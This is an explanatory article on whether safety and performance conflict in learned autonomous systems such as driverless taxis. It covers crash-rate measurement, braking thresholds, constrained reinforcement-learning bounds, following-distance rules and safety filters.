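# Safety, performance and commercial incentives in learned autonomous systems

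## What safety and performance mean in a learned autonomous system

A learned autonomous system is a machine that acts in the physical world without moment-to-moment human control and learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error, instead of following rules that programmers wrote by hand. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, and pavement delivery robots are another. Such a machine has to do a job, such as carrying a passenger across a city, and do it without hurting anyone. Engineers, economists and regulators disagree about how far these two aims conflict. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it arises because they use the same words for different quantities.

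### Learned and programmed driving

A programmer can write a rule that makes a car brake when something the size of a person is in the lane and within stopping distance. Other engineers can read that rule and test whether the software follows it. A learned driving system has no such rule. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers step by step to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples. The examples may be recordings of human drivers, which the network learns to imitate, or the system's own attempts in a simulator, which are rewarded when they go well. Whatever the network learns about pedestrians is spread across the numbers, and nobody can identify where it is stored.

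Commercial systems mix the two approaches. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, expanded its driverless ride service to 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a shift from many specialised modules, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for traffic lights, to a few large learned models. A separate layer then checks every path those models generate against physical limits and traffic law. Some competitors use a single network that turns sensor input into driving commands. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president argued that this adds risk, though Waymo has a commercial interest in making that argument.

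Learning appeals to developers because it is flexible, whereas no team could write a rule for everything a camera may pick up on a city street. But a learned system's mistakes are hard to foresee. Most driving is routine, and the difficult cases are in what engineers call the long tail, a huge number of situations that are each very rare. *Patronus* (2026), a paper on a driving architecture, gives the examples of a delivery truck double-parked in the only open lane and a worker waving traffic through a red light.

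These situations are hard to list and test one by one. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) notes that collisions, near misses and extreme cut-ins are so rare in driving logs that a model can fit ordinary driving and still fail when one occurs. Errors also compound. If a car that learned by imitation drifts slightly off the line a good driver would take, it reaches a position its training examples never covered, and its next error is likely to be larger. No list of these situations is complete, either. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of rare driving events, has 14 scenario types, from road debris to emergency vehicles, and the last is "other safety-relevant cases". Developers fill part of the gap with simulation, but someone still has to imagine or encounter an event before engineers can study it.

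Programmed systems share some of this problem, because the road is just as unpredictable for them. The online textbook chapter *Safety* notes that no hazard analysis technique guarantees a complete list of hazards for any kind of system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes two ways that learning makes the problem worse. Engineers cannot inspect a large network to find the gaps in what it has learned. Existing methods also do not reliably detect when a new input falls outside the training data, so a system can be badly wrong without warning.

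### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How much a mistake matters depends on whether a human is there to catch it. The standard vocabulary comes from an engineers' association: SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human supervises and stays responsible. At Level 4, driverless operation, the vehicle drives with no human supervisor inside, within set limits. (Level 3 lies between them: the human may stop watching the road but must take over on request.)

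Those limits are called the operating domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds in which a system may drive itself. The domain can be very narrow. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is what a system does instead of continuing, such as stopping or asking a remote human. SAE International defines fallback more narrowly, as the response to a system failure or to leaving the operating domain, and treats remote advice separately. Under its definitions, a Level 4 car must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop, without human help. The car may pull onto the shoulder or stop in its lane. A remote assistant can suggest a path around unexpected roadworks while the car continues to do the driving.

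Besides Waymo, four developers come up repeatedly in debates about safety and commerce. Tesla sells cars with driver assistance to private owners and has more recently started a robotaxi service. Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplies carmakers with cameras, chips and driving software. Uber ran a self-driving unit until 2021, when it sold the unit to the developer Aurora. One of the unit's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated robotaxis in San Francisco until one dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

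### How to measure each aim

Safety is how rarely a system causes or risks harm, so it comes in degrees. The National Academies treat risk as a combination of how often harm happens and how severe it is, and count a system as safe once that risk falls below a level society will tolerate. Someone has to choose that level. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports one such choice in a draft regulation, which would require manufacturers to show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) sent out on 30 July, the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the participating states object within six months.

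For cars, the usual measure of safety is crashes per million miles. Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and an estimated 0.21 for human drivers. To estimate the human rates, analysts start from police reports, weight them towards the districts where Waymo drives most, and raise the injury count because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported. Without that last correction, the human injury crash rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's.

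The definition of a crash matters just as much. Operators of driverless cars have to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers mostly don't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, looked at 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that a human driver would probably have had to report only 22% of them to the police. A raw count of robotaxi "crashes" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kinds of contact it includes.

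Performance is how well a system does its job apart from avoiding harm. It includes trip time, comfort, coverage and cost, so no single number captures it. California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, which is a measure of output. Using the same data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half the miles carried no passenger, which is a measure of cost. Waymo (2026) announced in October that it was expanding its coverage by nearly 250 square miles across five cities.

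Some quantities matter for both safety and performance. Smooth braking is more comfortable and gives the driver behind more time to react. Waymo grades its driving software with an automated "critic" that scores traffic-law compliance and braking comfort together. Each mile driven without a passenger also matters for both, because it costs money and exposes other road users to some risk.

Engineers who design controllers usually write the two aims down separately. In the formulation that Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, use, the designer looks for a policy π, a rule that turns what the system senses into an action, so as to

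minimise J subject to g(x, u) ≤ 0.

J is a cost that encodes the task, such as delay or energy use. The function g encodes a constraint that the system must respect in every state x and with every action u; for a car, g might be the minimum safe gap minus the actual gap. Theorems about what a learner gives up by respecting constraints start from set-ups like this one. *Safety* gives an example of leaving the constraint out, in which a pavement robot whose only objective is to arrive quickly may endanger cyclists by travelling too fast. In a learned system, the designer may only partly know J, g or the vehicle's behaviour and has to estimate the rest from data, so the estimated limit can be wrong.

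### One braking decision

SAE International describes a driverless car that stops when it detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, identifies the object as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The stop was a false alarm, a reaction to a hazard that didn't exist. If the object had been a block of concrete and the car had driven on, it would have failed to react to a real hazard, which is called a miss.

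Suppose the software gives each object a probability of being solid, and the car brakes whenever that probability exceeds a threshold. Take 1,000 objects, of which 900 are bags and 100 are solid. With invented but consistent numbers, the results might look like this:

| Car brakes if the chance of a solid object exceeds | False alarms (900 bags) | Misses (100 solid objects) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 30 |
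| 50% | 12 | 10 |
| 10% | 40 | 2 |
| 1% | 80 | 1 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the tradeoff worsens as the threshold falls. Lowering it from 90% to 50% avoids 20 collisions and adds 8 stops, while lowering it from 10% to 1% avoids one collision and adds 40 stops.

The threshold for braking depends on how bad each error is. If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M, braking has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of a solid object is above F / (F + M). If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a collision is a thousand times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the car will stop needlessly for many bags.

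False alarms can cause injuries as well as delay, because a car that brakes unnecessarily may get hit from behind. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to the human benchmark was smallest for front-to-rear collisions (48%, compared with 96% at intersections). This is a reason to check whether false alarms contribute, but the published totals can't show whether they do, because they don't separate crashes caused by needless stops from ordinary rear-end crashes at traffic lights.

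The National Academies consider it essentially impossible for statistical learning alone to make a detector reliable enough for a critical subsystem. They note that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, while standards for such subsystems can require failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since a car gets many looks at the same object and has more than one sensor, but the gap is still very large.

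### The frontier, and three questions about it

Every system that engineers could build with today's technology can be plotted as a point on a chart, with safety along the bottom and performance up the side. The frontier is the upper edge of these points, which shows the best performance the technology can reach at each level of safety. Where the frontier slopes downwards, a system on it can become safer only by performing worse, while a system below it can improve in both safety and performance. New technology pushes the frontier outwards.

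People who ask whether safety and performance conflict may be asking about a finished system, a developer's budget, or how technology develops over many years.

When the threshold is the only adjustable part of a finished system, there is a trade-off between the two errors. Every object that triggered the brakes at 50% still triggers them at 10%, so lowering the threshold can never add a miss or remove a false alarm. Even so, the system may be far below the frontier, and once needless stops start causing collisions, lowering the threshold further can make the car both slower and more dangerous.

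Besides adjusting the threshold, a developer divides money and engineers' time, and chooses a launch date and an operating domain. Engineers who spend a month on airport pick-ups can't spend it on school buses. A smaller domain leaves out difficult roads but reduces coverage. Some spending, however, serves both safety and performance. If a better sensor cut the false alarms in the table from 40 to 10 while misses stayed at two, passengers would get smoother trips and nobody would be less safe. Whether a budget forces a trade-off depends on which improvements are still available and what they cost.

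The trade-off between safety and performance may shrink as the technology improves, since better perception can reduce both misses and false alarms. A developer may use that improvement to reduce crashes, or to have vehicles drive faster and in worse weather. In the second case, passengers and investors will see progress while the crash rate stays the same.

The answers can differ, and even careful writers shift between the questions without saying so. The National Academies state that in safety-critical systems safety "cannot be compromised for other design considerations". Shortly afterwards they state that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation, citing the Wright brothers, who accepted more risk than anyone would now. These claims are hard to reconcile if they address the same question, but they are consistent if the first is about a product already in public use and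 the second is about how much risk a society should accept while engineers are still working out how to build one.

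## The view that safety always costs performance

The argument that safety always reduces performance begins with the mathematical fact that removing options from a list can't improve the best option on it. A safety constraint removes options, so a constrained system can at best match what the same system could achieve without the constraint. The argument applies to a fixed technology, where every behaviour the system could adopt is already on the list.

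### The price of a constraint

Write Π for the set of all policies that a car could follow, and Π_safe for the policies that respect some limit. If V(π) is the average reward that policy π earns, such as the number of trips it completes in a day, then

max V over Π_safe ≤ max V over Π.

Tightening the limit shrinks Π_safe, so the best available reward either falls or stays where it was. How far it falls depends on the problem, and there is a standard way to measure it. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, look for the policy that maximises a reward V_r while keeping a safety score V_g at or above a minimum α. They combine the two into a single expression:

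L(π, λ) = V_r(π) + λ (V_g(π) − α), with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ, called the multiplier, sets how heavily the algorithm penalises unsafe behaviour. While the safety score is below the minimum, the algorithm raises λ and adjusts the policy to the new penalty. At the solution, λ is the rate at which reward falls as the minimum rises, which economists call a shadow price. If λ is 3 trips per unit of safety score, raising the minimum by 0.1 reduces the reward by about 0.3 trips. Whenever λ is above zero at the solution, requiring more safety reduces the reward.

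### A worked example: how far behind to drive

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three were then at Mobileye, which wanted safety rules that would be affordable in millions of cars. In RSS, "safe" refers to whether the car shares responsibility for an accident, as *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) puts it. RSS does not promise that a car will never be in a crash, because other drivers can hit it whatever it does.

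One of the rules sets a minimum gap to the car in front. When both cars travel at speed v, the gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b_rear) − v² / (2b_front).

The formula describes a worst case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at b_front. During the response time ρ the rear car hasn't started to brake, and it may even be accelerating at a, so it covers vρ + ½aρ² and ends up going faster than before. It then brakes at b_rear, the weakest braking that its engineers can guarantee. The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. (Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small error in the original derivation.)

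Take both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s² and front-car braking of up to 8 m/s². The result depends heavily on the rear car's guaranteed braking:

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 15 m | 15 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 124 m | 83 m |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 56 m | 56 m |
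| Required gap | 83 m | 42 m |
| Time between successive cars | 2.9 s | 1.6 s |
| Cars per lane per hour | 1,225 | 2,307 |

The last two rows assume that every car in the lane is 5 m long and keeps exactly the required gap. Like *Ramp Metering to Maximize Freeway Throughput under Vehicle Safety Constraints* (2022), they convert a safe distance into a minimum time between front bumpers. The longer gap cuts the lane's capacity by 47%. *Communication and Computing Resource Optimization for Connected Autonomous Driving* (2020) reports the same pattern for cars that communicate with one another, with throughput inversely proportional to the safety distance.

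In this example, adding one metre to the gap reduces the lane's flow by about 14 cars an hour when the gap is 83 m and by about 49 when it is 42 m. These are shadow prices per metre, but the formula does not show how many crashes an extra metre prevents.

Slowing down recovers some of the capacity. At 15 m/s the car with the weaker guarantee needs a gap of only 28 m, and the lane carries about 1,640 cars an hour, but every trip takes twice as long. Mobileye seems to have recognised the problem, since its *responsibility sensitive safety* page lists a paper titled "Vision Zero: Can Roadway Accidents be Eliminated without Compromising Traffic Throughput?"

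The brakes on the two cars in the table may be identical. If a car can brake at 6 m/s² but its engineers can guarantee only 4, because the road may be wet or the tyres worn, it has to keep the longer gap. About half of the 83 m therefore comes from uncertainty about how well the car will brake. Better information would reduce that part, but the rest would remain as long as the car needs time to respond and the car in front might brake harder.

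### The cost of safety during learning

The inequality compares finished policies. While a learned system is still searching for a good policy, it collects less reward than it could. Regret is the total reward it loses during learning, compared with following the best policy the constraint allows. Even an unconstrained learner has some regret, because it must try actions to find out what they yield. On hard problems, regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, T. A learner that has lost 100 units of reward after 10,000 steps will have lost about 1,000 after a million, so its average loss per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

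A lower bound on regret is a level of regret that no algorithm can stay below on every problem. In 2023, two teams proved such bounds for problems with safety constraints, under different assumptions.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, considered a learner in an unfamiliar environment where each state has a hidden danger score and is unsafe if that score is over a limit. The learner gets only noisy readings of the scores, and only for states it visits. It starts without knowing any safe actions. Every excess over the limit counts as a violation, and safe steps do not cancel it.

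They proved that a learner that does reasonably well on every problem, with regret of at most a twenty-fourth of the maximum possible reward, must have violations that grow at least as fast as √T on some problem. They also constructed problems on which an unconstrained learner does unusually well, and showed that keeping violations low on these problems pushes regret back up to order √T. With one choice of their parameters, and ignoring constants, regret over a million steps rises from about 30 units to about 1,000. The larger figure is measured against the best *safe* behaviour, so it doesn't include any reward that the constraint permanently rules out.

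These are worst-case results that depend heavily on their assumptions. A carmaker starts with some prior knowledge, and it can let a learner make its worst mistakes in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. The difficulty comes mainly from states near the safety limit, which the learner has to visit many times to find out whether they are safe. When every unsafe state is clearly over the limit, the total violation of Xiong and colleagues' algorithm stays below a bound that does not grow with T.

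Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, gave the learner more information and demanded more of it. Their learner starts with one behaviour that it knows to be safe, and it knows which states could follow each action. In return, it has to respect the limit at every step. Their lower bound is the larger of two quantities. One grows with the square root of the number of attempts, much as regret does without constraints. The other is

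H / (24Δ²),

where H is the number of steps in an attempt and Δ is the margin between the danger of the known safe behaviour and the limit, less an allowance for how much the outcome of a single action can vary. With 100 steps and a margin of 0.1, this comes to about 417 units of lost reward. Halving the margin quadruples it to about 1,667. A learner with little room can try only behaviours that are barely riskier than the one it knows, and noise hides small differences.

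This quantity does not grow with more attempts, so ordinary regret eventually exceeds it. Safety would then add only a fixed loss at the start of learning. Shi and colleagues proved a less favourable guarantee for their own algorithm. In that guarantee, the main part of the loss is divided by the margin, so a small margin keeps adding to the loss for as long as learning continues. The true loss due to safety is somewhere between the two.

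Both teams assumed that somebody had set the limit in advance. Zuo and He dropped that assumption, giving the example of a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws. Their algorithm estimates the limit from experience. It can then set a strict limit by adding an allowance for error to the estimated minimum, or a lenient one by subtracting it. They conclude that strict limits reduce violations but increase regret, that lenient limits do the opposite, and that this trade-off is "fundamental".

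Their theorems don't quite establish that, because they give upper bounds on regret and violations, and comparing two upper bounds does not show which algorithm will do worse. The bounds all grow in proportion to √T but have different multipliers. The bound on regret under strict limits, for example, has an extra factor that increases with the number of states and actions. The idea is still plausible, and it matches the braking example, where engineers who assume 4 m/s² are using a strict limit. The allowance for error also shrinks as data accumulates, halving when the number of observations quadruples.

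### Two experiments from 2026

Experiments can show how much performance particular systems lose when they are made safer. In *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026) trained software to run the traffic lights at 16 junctions in a simulated grid. The software had to keep the average queue to at most 50 vehicles, the longest wait to at most 120 seconds, and throughput to at least 80% of a baseline.

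A Lyapunov constraint, a technique from control theory, enforces these limits. A learned function assigns each traffic state a number that increases with the network's distance from an uncongested state. When the limits are being broken, the software may choose only actions that are predicted to lower this number, within a small tolerance.

Removing the Lyapunov constraint raised the reward from 15.1 to 16.2 and lowered the share of episodes with no violation from 95.2% to 71.4%. Both changes are in the direction that the constraint argument predicts. The gain in reward could be noise, since it is only 1.1 and the 95% confidence interval on the full system's reward is ±1.7. The loss of safety is almost certainly real, since it is 23.8 percentage points and the interval on the full system's safety figure is ±2.1 points.

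The limits also concern queues and delays, not crashes, so the experiment tested a tradeoff between two kinds of service. The full system did better on both measures than PPO, a standard learning algorithm that the team ran without constraints, which scored 12.8 and avoided violations in 69% of episodes. The constraint lowered performance only relative to the same system without it.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, tested a harder problem. Simulated robots could observe their rewards but not their safety costs. They had to work out what was unsafe from 40 demonstrations in which people steered the robots with a keyboard. The table gives the reward followed by the safety cost (lower is better). SafeQIL is the paper's proposed method. VICRL is an earlier method that estimates the hidden constraints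 statistically and then learns to respect them.

| Task | Unconstrained learner | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyPointGoal1 (reach a goal among obstacles) | 27.47 / 49.15 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 21.87 / 62.97 | 11.39 / 0 |
| SafetyPointCircle2 (circle within boundaries) | 58.81 / 392.20 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 26.29 / 5.49 | 24.28 / 0 |
| SafetyCarButton1 (press buttons) | 19.49 / 299.27 | −3.81 / 70.11 | −14.12 / 34.65 | 14.11 / 0 |
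| SafetyCarPush2 (push an object) | 1.50 / 245.36 | −0.62 / 57.20 | −9.05 / 55.80 | 7.46 / 0 |

In the button task, VICRL cut the safety cost by 88% but failed to complete the task, with a reward far below zero. On SafetyPointGoal1, SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% but lost 81% of the reward, and VICRL did worse than the unconstrained learner on both measures. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, and some vary widely. For example, SafeQIL's cost of 70 in the button task has a standard deviation of 73.

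The human results in the table's last column weaken what would otherwise look like strong evidence that safety reduces performance. The human demonstrators had no safety cost on any task, and in the button task they earned 14.11, which is 72% of the unconstrained learner's reward. The constraint therefore can't explain most of the reward VICRL lost on that task. VICRL lost it because it had learned the task and its limits badly. In the pushing task, people earned about five times as much as the unconstrained learner, so that learner was also far from the best possible performance. On the other two tasks, people earned less than half of the unconstrained learner's reward. This is consistent with the constraint reducing performance, although a more skilful driver might have narrowed the gap.

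### The freezing robot

A safety constraint can also prevent a robot from doing anything useful. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this happens to robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd is dense enough, the robot's planning software classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. This is now known as the freezing robot problem.

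This happens because predictions become less certain the further ahead the software looks. Suppose its error in predicting a pedestrian's position can grow by half a metre for each second it looks ahead. Four seconds ahead, the pedestrian could be anywhere in a circle 4 m across. Three people walking side by side would then appear to block a walkway 10 m wide, even though there is plenty of room between them. If the constraint forbids any path through a place where somebody might be, the system can only stand still. In the inequality, Π_safe has shrunk to a single policy that earns almost nothing.

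Trautman and Krause argued that robots freeze mainly because their software treats people as obstacles that will keep to their paths whatever the robot does. A robot could therefore freeze even with good predictions of each individual. Real pedestrians make room for one another, so they built a model in which the robot and the people around it adjust to each other, and tested it on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building. The model's paths were about as good as those the pedestrians took, and sometimes better.

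Their result confirms that a strict constraint combined with a crude model of other people can destroy performance. But the robot with the better model got through because its planner could find more of the safe paths, not because it accepted more collisions. A driverless car merging into dense traffic faces a similar problem, since a gap may open only after the car begins to move over. Relying on others to make room has its own risk, though, because some of them won't.

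### When a constraint costs nothing

The inequality at the start of the argument has a "less than or equal to" sign, so it allows for cases where a safety limit doesn't reduce performance. If the best unconstrained behaviour already respects the limit, adding the limit changes nothing, and its multiplier is zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning Control with Optimality and Stability Guarantees*, derive the multiplier for a controller that has to keep a machine inside a safe region. Their formula gives zero wherever the action that is best for performance already meets the safety condition.

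RSS works similarly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. It must follow a prescribed response only when the gap is too short. On an empty road at night, the following-distance rule doesn't reduce performance. The 47% loss of capacity applies to a full lane, so the average loss over a whole day of driving would be much smaller.

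Wang and colleagues also measure how much safety and performance conflict at each moment by comparing the direction of the best action for the task with the direction of the safety correction. The scale runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two point the same way, and below zero the correction works against the task. Their controller weakens the part of the correction that lies along the task's direction, and they prove that this does not worsen overall performance on the task.

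In theory, making the whole correction gentler improves performance, and the machine stays safe however gentle the correction is, provided that the controller acts continuously. Real controllers update at intervals, which limits how gentle the correction can be in practice. In a simulation with 100 updates a second, a robot with a very gentle correction exceeded its speed limit of 15 m/s.

A limit that the ideal policy would never reach can still add safety, because it can block an action that a learned system proposes by mistake. Someone who believes that safety always reduces performance can object that a limit which changes nothing adds no safety, but this limit changes nothing only if the system is a perfect optimiser. A limit can also reduce performance before a car reaches it. Xiong and colleagues point out that some states look safe but leave no action that is sure to avoid danger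 later, so a car may have to slow down well before anything is visibly wrong.

The argument also depends on leaving harm out of the reward. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi earns $400 a day driving briskly, with $60 of expected harm from crashes; $380 driving cautiously, with $15 of harm; and $300 driving very cautiously, with $5 of harm. On earnings alone, each step towards caution is a loss. After subtracting the harm, the three styles are worth $340, $365 and $295. Cautious driving is then the best choice, so a constraint that rules out brisk driving doesn't reduce the best achievable reward.

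This objection depends partly on how performance is defined. If performance excludes harm, the cautious car still performs worse, because its passengers lose $20 worth of service regardless of what pedestrians gain. Counting the harm shows that the added safety is worth that loss, but does not remove it. Nor does it justify every further constraint. Moving from cautious to very cautious driving prevents $10 of harm but gives up $80 of earnings, so a strict enough limit reduces performance whether or not harm is counted.

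## The view that better systems need to trade less

The inequality in the previous section compares policies for one fixed system. Engineers who think safety and performance are compatible are usually thinking about a system that changes. In their view, a car brakes for an empty bag because it can't distinguish the bag from a block of concrete, and it keeps a longer gap because nobody is sure how well its brakes will work. They attribute the lost performance to this uncertainty, so they expect a car with better information to lose less.

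Proponents of this view also claim that most of today's systems are well below the frontier of safety and performance, so a better training method or planner could improve both at once.

### A detector that separates hazards better

Suppose a car's software condenses everything its sensors pick up about an object into one number, a hazard score. The scores of harmless objects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of real hazards follow a curve of the same shape with an average of d, so d is the separation between the two groups in standard deviations. The car brakes when the score exceeds a threshold t, which gives

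miss rate = Φ(t − d) and false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A developer who will accept one miss in 1,000 hazards has to set the threshold t at d − 3.09, where d is the separation. With a separation of 3, the threshold is −0.09, just below the score of an average harmless object, so the car brakes for 54% of harmless objects. With a separation of 5, the threshold rises to 1.91 and the car brakes for about 3% of them.

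| Separation (standard deviations) | False alarms at 1 miss in 1,000 | False alarms at 1 miss in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 76% |
| 4 | 18% | 39% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The last column shows how many more needless stops result from cutting misses by a further factor of ten. At a separation of 3, the increase is about 23 per 100 harmless objects. At 5 it is 7, and at 6 only 1. The trade-off never disappears, but it becomes small enough that passengers might not notice it.

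Adding a sensor is one way to increase the separation. If two sensors with separations d₁ and d₂ make independent errors, the best combination of their scores has a separation of √(d₁² + d₂²). For example, a camera with a separation of 3 and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) with a separation of 4 would together have a separation of 5.

Looking again with the same sensor helps less, because its errors tend to repeat. Three looks with independent errors would raise the separation from 3 to 5.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same glare affects every frame, three looks raise it only to 3.7, and more looks cannot raise it above 4.2.

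Training data can narrow the spread of scores within each group. A network trained on thousands of bags may learn that they flutter when cars pass, and then give nearly all of them a low score. Better prediction helps when the hazard is in the future. If the prediction error in the freezing robot example grew half as fast, the three pedestrians would block at most 6 m of the 10 m walkway.

The bell curves make the detector look better than it is, though, because they describe objects like those the engineers tested. A detector could have a measured separation of 5 on ordinary traffic and still have a much higher miss rate in rare cases.

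### Learning without breaking the limit

The lower bounds in the previous section prove that caution can reduce a learner's reward, but they don't rule out algorithms that lose little. By 2021, several algorithms guaranteed that regret and constraint violations would both grow with the square root of the number of attempts (K). In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) eliminated the violations and kept the √K rate for regret.

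The learner starts with one policy known to be strictly safe and repeats it until it has enough data to consider others. It then adds separate allowances for uncertainty to its estimates of each action's reward and safety cost. Both allowances shrink as it tries the action more often. Among the policies whose inflated cost is within the limit, it runs the one with the highest inflated reward. The reward allowance draws the learner towards unfamiliar actions, while the cost allowance keeps it away from those that might be dangerous.

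The safety margin still affects the regret. The main part of the bound is proportional to

H³ / (τ − c₀) × √K,

where H is the number of steps in an attempt, τ is the limit and c₀ is the cost of the known safe policy. Halving the margin τ − c₀ doubles this part. It is also H / (τ − c₀) times as large as the comparable part of some earlier bounds that allowed violations, which is a factor of ten for 100 steps and a margin of 10.

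"Zero violation" here means that, with high probability, every policy the learner runs has an *expected* cost within the limit. A single attempt can still exceed it. If the limit were an average of one collision per 1,000 trips, the guarantee would allow some collisions. The guarantee is weaker for a learner that has no safe policy to start from. Its total violation stays below a fixed bound, but safe attempts can offset unsafe ones in that total.

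A safety limit can also help a system learn. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied a machine whose position x changes according to

x(next) = a·x + b·u + noise,

where u is the control. The learner wants to keep x near zero with little effort, but it doesn't know a or b. It also has to keep the expected next position between two boundaries.

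If the controller always sets u in proportion to x, the two move together in the data, so the learner can't tell the effect of a from the effect of b. The usual remedy is to add random actions, which reduce performance. Near a boundary, however, the safety limit forces the controller to depart from its usual proportion. Those departures give the learner the variation it needs, and Schiffer and Janson call this "free exploration".

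They proved that regret then grows in proportion to √T over T steps, apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate even without constraints. Earlier guarantees for the constrained problem grew with T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the new result lowers the guaranteed limit on regret over a million steps from 10,000 units to 1,000.

The proof covers one position and one control, and the learner must start with a controller that is already safe. The noise must be large enough to have a fixed chance of spanning the distance between the boundaries. For a car, that would mean gusts regularly throwing it from one side of its lane to the other. With smaller noise, the guarantee goes back to T^(2/3). The theorem shows that learning safely need not be slower but, like the regret bounds in the previous section, it does not count the performance lost to the limit itself.

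### Safety filters

A safety filter is a separate component that checks each proposed action and replaces the unsafe ones. It lets engineers use a learned controller that they can't fully inspect. Waymo's onboard layer for checking paths has a similar role.

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) describes a filter that plans ahead. The learned controller proposes an action, and the filter searches for a short plan that starts as close to that action as possible, respects every limit, and ends in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. If the proposed action can itself start such a plan, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the machine takes the first action of the plan. A car approaching a blind junction could therefore keep its speed as long as it could still stop at the line.

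The filter repeats the search at every step. If its model is accurate, it never runs out of options, because it can always continue the previous plan and add one more backup action.

How much a safety filter reduces performance depends partly on computing power. For machines with more than three or four state variables, engineers usually can't calculate the full set of safe states, so they use a smaller set they can verify. The filter therefore blocks some safe actions. More computing power lets the system plan further ahead, so the filter can allow many of these actions without relaxing the safety standard.

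The guarantee depends on the model. An unexpected disturbance can push the machine into a state from which no acceptable plan exists, so the filter fails when it is most needed. Wabersich and Zeilinger added a second calculation that finds the smallest possible violation and steers the machine back towards safety. This reduces the time the machine spends in an unsafe state, but it can't undo a collision that happens in the meantime.

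Filters can also interfere with learning. When a filter replaces an action, what happens next no longer depends on what the learner proposed, so the learner gets little information about how to improve. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, replaced the abrupt switch with a blend:

action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action.

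The weight λ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the machine nears the edge of its safe region. The researchers called the method AutoSafe and tested it on four simulated tasks. The table gives the average return (higher is better) followed by the number of safety violations.

| Task | Unconstrained learner | Filter with abrupt switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 478.6 / 74.4 | 384.5 / 0 | 477.7 / 0 |
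| Regulate blood glucose | −155.0 / 24.4 | −124.0 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 |
| Fly a quadrotor to a goal | 0.6 / 2,437 | 17.5 / 50 | 740.8 / 0 |
| Guide a four-legged robot over rough ground | 601.5 / 1,896 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

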